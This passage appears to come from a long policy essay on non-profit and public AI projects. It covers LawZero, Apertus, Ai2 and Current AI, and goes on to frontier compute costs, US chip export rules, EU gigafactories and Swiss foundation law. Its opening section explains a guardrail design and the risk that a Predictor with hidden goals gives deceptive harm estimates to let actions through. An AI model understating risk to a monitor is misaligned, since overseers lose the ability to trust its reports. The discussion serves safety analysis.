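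Engineers would then train a neural network, called the Predictor, on the labelled data. It should approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideally consistent reasoner would give a statement after updating some initial beliefs on all the evidence. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, write the initial beliefs as P₀ and the dataset as Dₙ. The Predictor's estimate of how likely y is given x, Q(y | x), should be close to P₀(y | x, Dₙ). The Predictor can answer directly. Alternatively, a second component, the Explainer, can suggest intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the system averages its estimates over them. This second method is slower but should be more reliable, and it leaves a chain of reasoning that people can inspect.

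The last part is the guardrail. When an agent proposes an action, the Predictor estimates the chance of a specified harm if the action goes ahead and the chance if it does not. The guardrail compares the two as log-odds, where a probability p has log-odds of ln(p / (1 − p)), and blocks the action if

log-odds(harm if the system acts) − log-odds(harm if it abstains) > α,

where α is a threshold that people choose in advance. For example, if an agent's plan would raise the risk of a data breach from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent, the difference is about 2.3. A guardrail with α set at 1 would block the plan, and one with α set at 3 would let it through. A rise from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand gives almost the same difference, so a strict threshold would also block many actions whose absolute risk is tiny.

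A guardrail doesn't work if the Predictor gives it deceptive estimates, and a Predictor with a preference for some outcome could understate the danger of actions that lead to it. LawZero's answer is a training rule that Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. Under this rule, nothing that happens in the world after a prediction is released may affect how engineers train or select the Predictor. This rules out the common method of rewarding a model for the results it achieves.

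They argue that a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Only a tiny share of all possible Predictors would do this, and training under the rule does not directly favour them. They prove that training is unlikely to produce one, given assumptions about the training process and how rare such Predictors are.

The proof concerns hidden goals inside the Predictor, which is less than the phrase "safe by design" suggests. It does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or people who deliberately use an honest Predictor to do harm, for example by forecasting the consequences of a cyberattack they are planning. Much of the argument also depends on the labelling step, which exists only as a list of requirements without a finished algorithm. And even a perfect Predictor would miss a danger if the training data contained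 no hint of it.

Guardrails also face two practical problems that the mathematics does not cover. A guardrail much weaker than the agent it monitors could fail to understand what the agent is doing, even though checking a plan may be easier than making one. According to Weights & Biases, LawZero ultimately aims to build guardrails at least as capable as the frontier models they monitor, so a safety laboratory would still need near-frontier capability. The companies or users who run agents would also have to install the guardrail and accept its refusals, which slow their work and lose them sales.

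*How to keep AI in check*, an enthusiastic November 2026 article from Be Giant, predicts that LawZero will demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Until then, the case for Scientist AI is theoretical, though its assumptions are more explicit than those of most safety plans.

### Apertus

Apertus, Latin for "open", is the closest thing to a public model from a supposed haven. Researchers at ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, trained it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. No foundation or treaty backs it. The universities had a large machine available because the supercomputing centre had invested "way before the hype", as the ETH researcher Mennatallah El-Assady put it in Digital Watch's *Democratizing AI* (2025).

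Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. El-Assady distinguished it from merely open-weight models because the team documented every step so that others could repeat the work. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets companies as well as researchers use and modify the model. According to the project's technical report, *Apertus* (2025), the team trained both versions on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 40 per cent of the data was in languages other than English, including Swiss German and Romansh.

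The team also tried to respect the wishes of people who had put their text online. Many website owners now ask AI developers not to collect their pages. The team applied these refusals retroactively, removing pages that older collections had gathered before the owners objected. During training, they excluded a small share of tokens from the model's learning target, which made it less able to recite passages word for word. In the final stage, they used a charter of values to shape its answers on contested subjects.

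Training the larger version of Apertus took up to 4,096 Nvidia GH200 chips in the Alps supercomputer in Lugano. The project's staff, funding and data rules are Swiss, but it depended on American hardware.

On six tests of common sense and language understanding, the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus averaged 67.5 per cent before its final training. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, from July 2024, averaged 67.3, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, from that September, averaged 69.8. So two universities, on their first attempt, matched a large company's year-old model of the same size. But these tests are fairly easy, and Apertus was clearly weaker than its commercial rivals at mathematics and programming. Much of the recent progress in both had come from training that rewards a model for getting checkable answers right, which the team had not used.

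Apertus seems most useful as a base for other public projects. In the Digital Watch discussion, Leslie Teo of AI Singapore said that multilingual models from Switzerland let his team build for Southeast Asia without starting from scratch. ETH Zurich and EPFL have also agreed with Stanford University to develop open multimodal models, which handle more than text. The memorandum of understanding, signed at Davos, also covers shared datasets, tests and researcher exchanges, according to Digital Watch's *Stanford and Swiss institutes unite on open AI models*, though such memoranda rarely oblige anyone to pay for a training run.

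### ICAIN

The Swiss foreign ministry, the same two universities and partners abroad launched the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) in January 2024. It connects researchers with the computing power, data and skilled people they lack. ICAIN is deliberately decentralised, and its partners donate time on computers they already own. This structure is almost the reverse of CERN's, although Mary-Anne Hartley, who leads ICAIN's work on health and humanitarian aid, called it a "CERN for AI".

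ICAIN works on applications in three areas: climate and agriculture, health and humanitarian action, and education. It has no general model of its own. Its most prominent projects in 2025 were Meditron, a medical model that clinicians can test and criticise through an online platform, and Legitron, which answers questions about international humanitarian law. Researchers built both with the International Committee of the Red Cross. Other projects deal with weather prediction and plant disease.

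Meditron began as a version of Meta's Llama that researchers retrained on medical texts, so this public project relied on Meta's decision to release Llama's weights. Sharing computers helps a hospital or an agricultural institute far more than it helps a frontier project, which needs its chips in one place. Hartley said that academic work needed more funding to match well-financed companies.

### The Allen Institute for AI

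The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has the longest record of the organisations here. Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, set it up in Seattle in 2014, and his fortune has supplied most of its money. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million over five years for Ai2 to build open models for scientific research, with just over half from Nvidia.

Ai2 released the first of its OLMo language models in February 2024. With each model, it has published the training data, code, and intermediate and final weights. It also offers a tool that searches the training data for passages matching a model's answer. Outsiders can therefore study how a model learned a fact or an unwanted behavior, which they cannot do with closed models or most open-weight ones. This is probably the clearest contribution non-profit developers have made to safety research.

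Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. It trained the larger one on about 6 trillion tokens, using up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. The version trained to reason step by step trailed Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B on tests of knowledge but came close to it in mathematics, even though Ai2 had used only about a sixth as much text.

Ai2 used its commercial competitors' open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen, to write some of the examples that Olmo 3 learned to reason from. This is common practice and saves a great deal of money, but a developer that trains on the output of other companies' models will find it hard to overtake them. It would also suffer if Alibaba and others stopped publishing their weights.

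Ai2 is an American non-profit with a federal grant, so the US government could pressure it more easily than a Swiss foundation. Publishing its work protects it, much as with RISC-V. The government could block the next release with an order, but thousands of people already have copies of the earlier ones.

### Current AI

Current AI has more money than Ai2's new project or Apertus. It launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 with $400 million from governments, charities and companies, and hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years. *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (Kahn, 2025) lists Google and Salesforce as core corporate partners, and the Ford and MacArthur foundations among the charities. France led eight other supporting countries, including Germany, Switzerland, Kenya and Chile. The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France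 and DeepMind* puts the French government's contribution at €100 million.

This list of backers is the most international in the group. The chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, told TechCrunch, "They're not investors, they're funders", meaning that nobody expects a financial return. Google may still have preferences about how far a free public alternative should compete with its own models.

Current AI's plans avoid that conflict for now. Martin Tisné, who helped to create it as France's envoy for public-interest AI, told Kahn that the main shortage was data rather than computing power. Governments hold medical and administrative records that are not on the internet and could support small models for particular uses. This diagnosis is plausible for a cancer model or a tool in a neglected language, but it does not apply to frontier models, whose developers spend enormous sums on chips.

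Current AI made its first grants in 2026. They totalled $3.2 million, less than 1 per cent of the commitments, and went to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. The grants pay for projects such as datasets in more than fifty African languages and offline tools that keep Indigenous communities' data in their own territory. Current AI also worked with an Indian government language unit on Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection.

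Current AI's most ambitious product is Alpha Chat, an open-source chatbot that ten organisations, including Hugging Face and Mozilla, assembled in seven weeks. Each contributed a part, such as a model, safety software or computing power. Current AI has also agreed with the Japanese company Sakana AI to build a shared set of open tools for Japanese and for communities that large models serve badly. Bdeir rejects size as the measure of success, calling it "the Big Tech paradigm". That is fair for a grant-maker trying to serve small languages, but the quality of a chatbot made from existing parts is limited by the best model someone will contribute.

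### The widening gap

Test scores go out of date quickly, so training computation is a steadier way to compare these projects with the frontier. A standard estimate for models of this type is six operations per weight per training token. Apertus has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

The table also includes two earlier public models. More than a thousand volunteer researchers, coordinated by the company Hugging Face, built BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, built Falcon 180B. The research group Epoch AI estimated the figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 because the models' developers did not publish them.

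| Model | Developer | Released | Approximate training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ |
| BLOOM | International volunteers | 2022 | 4 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Falcon 180B | Abu Dhabi government institute | September 2023 | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public universities | September 2025 | 6 × 10²⁴ |
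| Olmo 3 32B | Ai2 | November 2025 | 1 × 10²⁴ |

Public developers have increased the computation they use to train models roughly fifteenfold since BLOOM, but they have fallen much further behind companies. BLOOM used slightly more computation than GPT-3 had two years earlier. Apertus came out two and a half years after GPT-4 and used less than a third as much computation. It used about one eightieth as much as Grok 4, which was released two months before it.

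Better data and methods, not just more computation, can make a model more capable, and they let Olmo 3 outperform much larger models from a few years earlier, including BLOOM. But the leading companies have improved their methods too, and they use far more chips. By late 2026 both the best closed models and the best Chinese open-weight models were well ahead of anything these non-profit and public organisations had released.

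Limited funding explains much of the gap between these organisations and the frontier, but not all of it, because none of them set out to match the frontier. The Swiss team wanted a lawful multilingual model, Ai2 wants science that others can repeat, and Current AI wants neglected communities to have tools of their own. They have done these things well on small budgets, so the gap is weak evidence about what a non-profit could do with billions of dollars and the single aim of matching the frontier.

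OpenAI was the one non-profit that did aim for the frontier. It was still a pure non-profit in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, then among the best language models in the world, but training a leading model cost well under a million dollars at the time. OpenAI set up its capped-profit subsidiary in March 2019.

No non-profit has had to guard a frontier model either. The weights of Apertus and Olmo are public, so nobody needs to steal them, and a government that wants to use the models for surveillance can download them without asking permission. LawZero may be the first that has to guard one, because Bengio has long argued that some of this research should stay secret.

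## What a frontier model would cost in money, chips and staff

Estimates of the cost of catching up with the frontier range from a few billion dollars to half a trillion. The low figures come from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, whose *Blueprint* argues that middle powers could catch up by pooling their resources. The high figure comes from Anton Leicht, a policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In *The Moonshot*, written in June 2026, days after the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models, Leicht (2026) puts the whole project at about $500 billion over four years. The estimates conflict less than they seem to, because the *Blueprint* estimates the cost of single training runs and single clusters of chips, while Leicht's figure covers an organisation that has to keep up year after year.

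### The price of one training run

The *Blueprint* projects these costs for the largest run and the largest cluster of each year, in billions of dollars:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading computing cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

The training costs extrapolate from Epoch AI's estimate that training Grok 4 cost xAI $480 million. They grow 2.4-fold a year, the rate at which the cost of the largest models grew from 2016 to 2024. After three years, the cost is $0.48 billion × 2.4³, or about $6.6 billion. The cluster figures start from the $3 billion that xAI's hardware for Grok 3 cost and grow 1.9-fold a year. A run costs much less than the cluster it uses because its estimated cost includes only the share of the hardware's working life that the run takes up.

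Small changes in the growth rate greatly change the projected cost. If costs tripled each year, the leading run of 2028 would cost about $13 billion. The *Blueprint* also lists higher forecasts, including Dario Amodei's of $5 billion to $10 billion per run by 2026, and repeats Epoch AI's warning that the underlying method has significant limitations. The run costs exclude salaries, and the cluster costs cover chips, servers and networking but not the building or its power supply.

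The *Blueprint* also says that these are not annual budgets, since a leading laboratory may carry out several such projects a year, along with many experiments that fail. It says that keeping up using existing methods and domestic hardware would cost more than any single middle power could sustain without something like a wartime economy. Its optimism therefore depends on sharing costs and finding cheaper methods. It cites DeepSeek and Mistral, a Chinese and a French developer that spent less than the leaders, as evidence for cheaper methods, but acknowledges that their models, though comparable to the frontier, were still below it.

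A rental price from 2026 suggests that the projections were already too low. According to Leicht, Anthropic was paying xAI $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, to rent a single cluster. The *Blueprint* had projected that the leading cluster of 2026 would cost $5.7 billion to buy.

### The price of a whole programme

Leicht bases his estimate on what one major American laboratory had already scheduled. He thinks a new project would need fewer chips to serve customers but perhaps more for research, and estimates a total of about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts. The final training run would use only some of these chips. The rest would be used for experiments, further training after that run, and the project's own coding agents (AI systems that write and test software for its researchers).

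| Item | Cost over four years ($ billion) | Could a non-profit drop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Buying existing AI firms | 25 | Yes, by recruiting people individually |
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 | No |
| Renting computing until the data centres open | 25 | Only by starting later |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 | Only if the host country paid |
| Staff | 65 | Partly, if people accepted less |
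| Access to foreign AI agents | 3 | Yes, at a cost in speed |
| Political compensation | 80 | Mostly |
| Total | 486–511 | |

Political compensation, which Leicht calls "effectively a package of bribes", means payments to keep the support of voters and industry. Examples are electricity subsidies, money for towns near data centres, and dividends for people whose jobs the project affects.

Leicht says he is no expert on chips and data centres, and that his numbers for them could be off by a lot but should have the right order of magnitude. The parts of his staff bill add up to $62.5 billion, not the $65 billion he gives. He also budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers over four years, but at his stated pay of $5 million to $8 million a year they would cost $3 billion to $4.8 billion. Correcting both figures would barely change the total. Leicht doubts that governments will ever pay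 for such a project and wrote his essay partly to show why, so he had no reason to keep the price down. The *Blueprint* was written to win support for a partnership, and a high price would not have helped its case.

Most of the difference comes from computing. Buying the *Blueprint*'s leading cluster every year from 2025 to 2028 would cost about $40 billion, roughly a seventh of what Leicht allows for chips and data centres. Another part comes from the rising amount of computing needed to compete. In late 2024, Reddel and Pataki's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimated that a European laboratory would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units to compete by 2026. Each unit holds two Blackwell chips, making about 400,000 chips in total. Leicht's figure, less than two years later, was more than seven times as high.

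On Leicht's assumptions, a non-profit that bought no companies and left political compensation to governments would still need $381 billion to $406 billion. More than four fifths of that would go on chips, data centres, rented computing and power, for which a non-profit would get no discount. In Leicht's version, governments would own shares in the laboratory, as European states do in the aircraft manufacturer Airbus, and could sell some of them if it succeeded. Limits on selling early would discourage governments from leaving. A foundation has no shares, so its funders would be making a gift and would need some other reason to stay.

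Existing non-profits operate on a far smaller scale. Leicht's total is more than a thousand times Current AI's $400 million in commitments and about two thousand times what LawZero has raised from governments and donors. CERN's annual budget is somewhat more than a billion Swiss francs, which Leicht's project would spend in less than a week. Even if the OpenAI Foundation had sold its whole stake at the October 2025 valuation of about $130 billion, it could have paid for only a quarter of the project.

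Governments could find the money if they wanted to. Leicht compares the $500 billion to Germany's special debt packages, and in 2025 Germany approved a €500 billion infrastructure fund to spend over twelve years. Anthropic's computing commitments alone come to roughly $800 billion, by Mowshowitz's reading of its 2026 securities filing. That figure includes the cost of serving paying customers, so it overstates what a research laboratory would need. But it still makes Leicht's estimate look plausible as the price of competing with one such company.

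### Chips that Washington can withhold

A foundation would need access to American chips as well as money, because US companies design nearly all the chips suitable for training a frontier model. The *Blueprint* acknowledges in its notes that computing power "in practice" means American chips, and that its plan assumes continued access to them.

Switzerland has already seen how quickly that access can change. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the "AI diffusion" rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which covered chips and model weights. The rule exempted close partners such as Germany, Canada and the Netherlands, but put Switzerland in a middle group with a quota. CH++'s *U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips Severely Restrict Switzerland’s AI Potential* calculated the quota at about 16,500 modern chips a year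 from 2025 to 2027. The law firm Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* gives a consistent figure, a basic limit of 50,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 for a middle-group country over the whole period.

That would have been enough for several machines like Alps, the supercomputer that trained Apertus, which has 10,752 chips. But the limit was about a sixtieth of the number Leicht thinks a frontier project needs, and other Swiss buyers would have had to share it. Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance* reported that a special status with strict security conditions could have raised the limit to about 320,000. The Swiss economics minister, Guy Parmelin, said he did not understand why Switzerland was in the second category. Under these limits, Berlin or Montreal would have been a safer location for a frontier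 laboratory than Geneva.

The quota never took effect, because the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before most companies had to comply. According to the law firm O'Melveny, exporters could keep shipping to Switzerland without extra licence reviews. But officials kept returning to the idea. In March 2026 Alper and Nellis of Reuters saw a draft rule that might have required foreign countries to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees before buying 200,000 chips or more. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft about a week later, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

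The current rule dates from 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule formally removes most of the January 2025 system, including the special export category for model weights. The rule requires licences for chips going to several groups of countries the United States considers risky, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of smuggling concerns. Switzerland is in none of these groups, so an ordinary Swiss laboratory can buy American chips without a quota or a country-based licence.

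The new rule might also restrict chip sales to an international foundation. It requires a licence, anywhere in the world, for chips that will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s across all of a provider's linked data centres. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop such companies from getting round chip controls by renting computers in third countries. But if a foundation open to all states, like the hub Fischer and Wenger proposed, gave Chinese companies more computing than the threshold allows, its suppliers would need American permission to sell it chips. The rule also covers changes of use after delivery, so admitting those companies later would not avoid it.

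In its first two years, a four-year building programme that began in January 2025 would have faced a quota, the quota's withdrawal, a draft of a new worldwide system and a rule about its customers. The current rule is interim, and the Commerce Department is taking comments on it until January 2027.

### Leicht's counter-threat

Leicht expects Washington to block the chip sales if it takes the project seriously, and he proposes a deterrent he calls a "coercion shield". If the United States stopped selling chips to the project, the coalition would stop selling the United States what it needs to make them. The coalition's strongest leverage is extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines. The coalition could also withhold raw materials and, if East Asian countries joined, memory chips. The threat would be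 aimed at Nvidia as much as at the government, because Nvidia wants to keep both its foreign customers and its supplies and would have good reason to lobby for leaving the project alone.

Leicht himself calls this "a highly risky bet". The coalition would use its best bargaining power to protect one project, leaving less to secure access to American models or resist pressure over trade and defence. He names the EU, Canada and Australia as likely founding members but doubts that South Korea and Japan would reliably join, so the coalition may not be able to threaten to withhold memory chips. The United States could also offer individual members data centres and exemptions in return for leaving.

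The shield also works only while American officials think the project will probably fail and is not worth a fight. They would care most about stopping it as it approached the frontier, when it would most need new chips.

A foundation could not make this threat, since only states can restrict exports. It would have to ask its member governments to risk a trade war for it. If they agreed, the United States would have good reason to see the laboratory as a tool of those governments, even if its statutes required it to be neutral.

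### Europe's gigafactories

The EU has the most ambitious public plan for computing among the middle powers. It wants up to seven "gigafactories", data centres large enough to train frontier models. The *Blueprint* assumed five would exist by 2027, each with more than 100,000 chips.

By the end of November 2026, nobody had won a contract to build an AI gigafactory. The EU's supercomputing body, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, opened bidding on 30 July. An earlier informal call had drawn 77 proposals for 60 sites, according to the European Commission's *AI Gigafactories*. But Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that no bids had arrived, and the Commission moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December.

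The organisers have since extended both parts of the call again. Bids for the first part are now due on 4 February 2027 because member states needed more time to approve their contributions, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Bids for the second are due on 30 December, to give bidders more time to prepare, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). The Commission still hopes to choose winners in early 2027. They would then have up to 18 months to start operating, so they would start in the second half of 2028 at the latest if the timetable holds.

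The funding is also uncertain. The plan calls for about €10 billion from the EU and member states and more than €20 billion from private investors. Only about €1 billion of this was committed at the launch, Stan reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026). Most of the public share has to come from the next EU budget, which starts in 2028, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

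Even if all seven sites open with 100,000 chips each, their combined 700,000 would be less than a quarter of Leicht's requirement, and a foundation would have to share them with researchers, start-ups, companies and public authorities across Europe. The hardware would still be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure it, as part of the follow-up to a trade deal with the United States.

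The plan's €30 billion for 700,000 chips works out to about €43,000 per chip including the data centre, roughly half of what Leicht assumes. He adds a premium for inexperience and for buying in a tight market, while the European figure is a target that no builder has yet agreed to meet. At the European figure, his total would fall to around $350 billion.

### Paying researchers without shares

Hiring staff is the second problem that money only partly solves. Leading American laboratories pay largely in shares, which could make their employees very rich. A foundation has no shares to offer, so it would have to pay the difference in cash or find people who care less about money.

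According to Leicht, paying staff in cash would mean packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars for each of about seven founders, and $5 million to $8 million a year for each of about 150 senior researchers. A further 3,000 technical staff would cost $40 billion over four years, or more than $3 million a person each year. Compensating recruits for the shares they would forfeit by leaving their old employers would cost at least another $10 billion.

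He wants most of the staff to come from frontier laboratories because they know unpublished methods. He calls hiring them "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage", and the plan comes close to breaching the trade-secret duties they would still owe their former employers. He expects the opportunity to learn methods this way to shrink as laboratories keep their teams more separate and internal AI systems reduce the need for staff to share information.

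The *Blueprint* is more hopeful about recruitment. It found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar came from or worked in a country other than the United States or China, and it suggests that middle powers could "call home" many of them. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who left France twenty years ago and has a family and a fortune in California counts towards it. Citations also measure the influence of papers, whereas a frontier project needs thousands of engineers who can keep a huge training run from failing, many of whom publish little.

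Belief in the mission makes up part of the gap in pay. When OpenAI was a pure non-profit, it paid its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million for 2016, and he told *The New York Times* that he had turned down offers several times as high. But another of its best-known researchers, Ian Goodfellow, returned to Google after about a year, and in 2019 OpenAI began giving employees a financial stake. A cause can attract a few dozen exceptional people for below-market pay, but OpenAI's history gives little reason to think that it can attract three thousand that way while rivals are making their staff rich.

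High pay doesn't guarantee success either. Both the *Blueprint* and Leicht point to Meta, which had abundant money and chips but still struggled to reach the frontier. The *Blueprint* blames a shortage of leading researchers, while Leicht, writing after Meta had spent heavily on poaching them, blames internal turmoil. Both therefore consider it important who leads the project. Reddel and Pataki likewise recommend hiring famous scientists first to attract others, as the British and American AI safety institutes did with Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano. Bengio fills that role at LawZero. These organisations are good evidence that a respected leader can build a research group, but none has had to staff a frontier training programme.

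Even if Leicht's 3,000 technical staff accepted $500,000 a year because they believed in the mission, the project's total cost would fall by only about 7 per cent. Their pay would fall from $40 billion to $6 billion.

Leicht expects AI agents to make up most of the workers at a frontier developer in 2027. A new laboratory would start with no agents of its own and would have to rent them from competitors. He notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones. An order like the one of June 2026 could also cut off the laboratory's access to agents overnight. Until the laboratory had trained a good model itself, its researchers would work more slowly than its competitors' researchers.

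### Adapting open-weight models instead

A foundation could avoid nearly all of these costs by downloading and adapting a model that someone else has trained, as the makers of Meditron did with Llama. The case for this has strengthened as open-weight models have improved. In November 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reported that some of them were only three months behind the closed frontier in certain capabilities, but that released open models were more than six months behind closed ones overall.

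Leicht expects his project to produce a rudimentary model a few months behind the frontier once the first data centres are running, and perhaps to reach the frontier about two years after launch. Until then, governments would be spending an average of about $125 billion a year on a model no better than those anyone can download for free.

These lags are limited as evidence because they compare open-weight models with publicly available closed models, and leading laboratories have stronger models that they have not released.

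The *Blueprint* makes four replies to anyone who would rather adapt than build:

1. Licences restrict use. Meta's Llama licence, for example, forbids most military applications, and a government should not rely on a model that it may lose the right to use.
2. Governments may stop the releases. Once open-weight models become capable enough to help with weapons, security agencies will press developers to keep them closed, and the gap will widen.
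3. The market may favour a few winners. Training costs a great deal and serving each extra user costs little, so the leaders can grow faster than anyone behind them.
4. Following gets more expensive. The leaders earn revenue to reinvest, the follower's whole economy works with weaker tools, and the follower needs constant subsidy to avoid slipping further. If AI systems take over AI research, those with the best systems will pull away.

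The licensing reply is the weakest for a civilian foundation, which could choose models with permissive licences and would probably not want military uses. The danger that releases will stop is much more serious. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so a foundation that adapted them would still depend on one country, whose companies and government would decide what to publish next. The last two replies matter most to states that want to compete economically, and much less to an organisation that wants to build a medical model or support a neglected language.

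Leicht argues against the middle course of being a "fast follower", which trains its own models and stays a few months behind. If the United States locks away its best models, he argues, a follower can no longer study or imitate them, and being second doesn't help. If it doesn't lock them away, everyone can buy access. Either way, the follower has wasted its money. He thinks a frontier project that falls short would also have wasted its money, but according to the *Blueprint*, even a partial success would leave its members with trained people, good data and useful infrastructure.

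Leicht's dilemma leaves out a temporary loss of access, which had just occurred. In June 2026, access to Anthropic's two newest models disappeared for a little under three weeks. A hospital or ministry that had built its work around one of them would have benefited from having a slightly worse model on its own computers, and that kind of backup costs very little compared with $500 billion. Leicht grants part of this, since he lists secure access and training on confidential data among the benefits of having a follower at home.

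The substitute's value therefore depends on the foundation's purpose. It suits basic research, most public services and some safety research, because outsiders can examine the weights directly. It cannot give anyone a frontier model, so it doesn't suit safety research that requires the strongest systems. Its supply is less fragile than access to a closed model, because a developer that stops publishing cannot recall the copies people already have. The foundation would then keep its last model running but fall further behind each month.

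## Who would govern the institution

Whether an institution trains its own models or adapts other people's, someone in it has to decide what happens to them. Supporters often leave that decision for later. Brundage lists decision-making and legal status among the questions his definition of a "CERN for AI" leaves open.

Most of the possible governance structures are variations on either a private foundation or a body of member states. A private foundation's board chooses its own successors and must follow the founder's stated purpose. In a body of member states, governments vote in a council.

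### How Swiss law controls a foundation's board

The founder of a Swiss foundation fixes its purpose in a deed, and the board then decides how to pursue it. Because no owners or members can replace the board, Switzerland introduced public supervision in 1912. The Federal Supervisory Authority for Foundations (FSAF) oversees foundations that work nationally or internationally, so it would probably supervise an AI foundation.

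Jakob explains in *The Restructuring and Further Developing of Foundations* that a foundation's supervisor may check whether the board's decisions are lawful, but not whether a different decision would have been better. It can step in if the board decided improperly, for instance by relying on irrelevant considerations. Suppose a safety report called a model's risks moderate and the board released the model. The supervisor could object if the board had ignored the report, but not because it thought moderate risks were too high.

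The Civil Code sets a different test for each kind of change to the deed:

- **Minor amendments** need an objective justification and must not harm anyone else's rights.
- **The organisation**, including the structure of the board, can change if this is urgently necessary to preserve the assets or safeguard the purpose.
- **The purpose** can change only if its meaning or effect has shifted so far that the foundation has plainly become estranged from what the founder intended.
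- **The founder** can ask for a new purpose or organisation after ten years, but only if the original deed reserved that right.

Jakob complains that supervisors often refuse to change a foundation's purpose until it has become impossible to fulfil, which is stricter than the code requires. This strictness would stop the board of an AI foundation from quietly dropping safety from its purpose under commercial pressure, but it could also hold a foundation to a deed that named the wrong technology. Ten years is a long wait in this field. In late 2016, nobody had yet published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models.

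Removing a board member is also difficult. Neri-Castracane, Pfammatter and colleagues (2025), in *Swiss foundation and association law*, review a case in which a foundation's board dismissed one of its members with the FSAF's approval. In November 2024 the Federal Administrative Court ordered his reinstatement. It called dismissal a last resort for proven incapacity, objective incompetence or persistent inaction, and said milder options existed, such as conciliation or a commissioner to assist the board. By that standard, it could be hard to remove a member who was competent and hard-working but reckless about AI risk.

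The same review describes a ruling relevant to any foundation that owns a company, as OpenAI's partly does. The foundation held 80 per cent of a firm. The firm's directors, most of whom also sat on the foundation's board, closed its main business, and the foundation's supervisor appointed an administrator. The Zurich Administrative Court overturned the appointment in December 2024. It held that supervisors should keep out of corporate management, that overlapping boards were not in themselves a conflict of interest, and that only a clear statement in the statutes could oblige the foundation to keep a particular business going. A founder who wants an AI company to keep its safety team therefore has to write that into the statutes.

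Supervisors are also short of staff. At the end of 2023, the FSAF had 26 employees for 5,281 foundations, or about 200 foundations each. That year a court ordered the Swiss state to pay one foundation CHF 10 million for an unlawful act by the supervisor in 2001, which gives officials a reason to be cautious. The FSAF still uses its powers, and in 2025 the press reported that the Jörg G. Bucherer Foundation had an administrator. But an agency of this size is unlikely to employ anyone who can judge whether a training run is safe.

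### The Tezos Foundation

In July 2017 Arthur and Kathleen Breitman, who had designed a blockchain called Tezos, raised $232 million in cryptocurrency from the public within days. The money went to a new foundation in Zug. According to Swissinfo's *Johann Gevers steps down from Tezos Foundation board*, the foundation was meant to fund the project and keep some distance between the Breitmans and the public's money. Johann Gevers chaired the foundation's three-member board. The Breitmans' company kept the code, which the foundation would later acquire by buying the company.

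By October the two sides had fallen out. The Breitmans accused Gevers of drawing up his own contract with excessive pay, and he said they were attacking his character, according to CoinDesk's *Tezos Board Reshuffled As Johann Gevers Steps Down* (2018). Gevers also said their attempt to influence the foundation broke Swiss law. They replied with a legal opinion that anyone may seek a director's removal for mismanagement, Fortune (2017) reported. But they had no vote on the board, so they could only ask for his removal. The project stalled for months, while rising cryptocurrency prices increased the foundation's assets to more than $1 billion.

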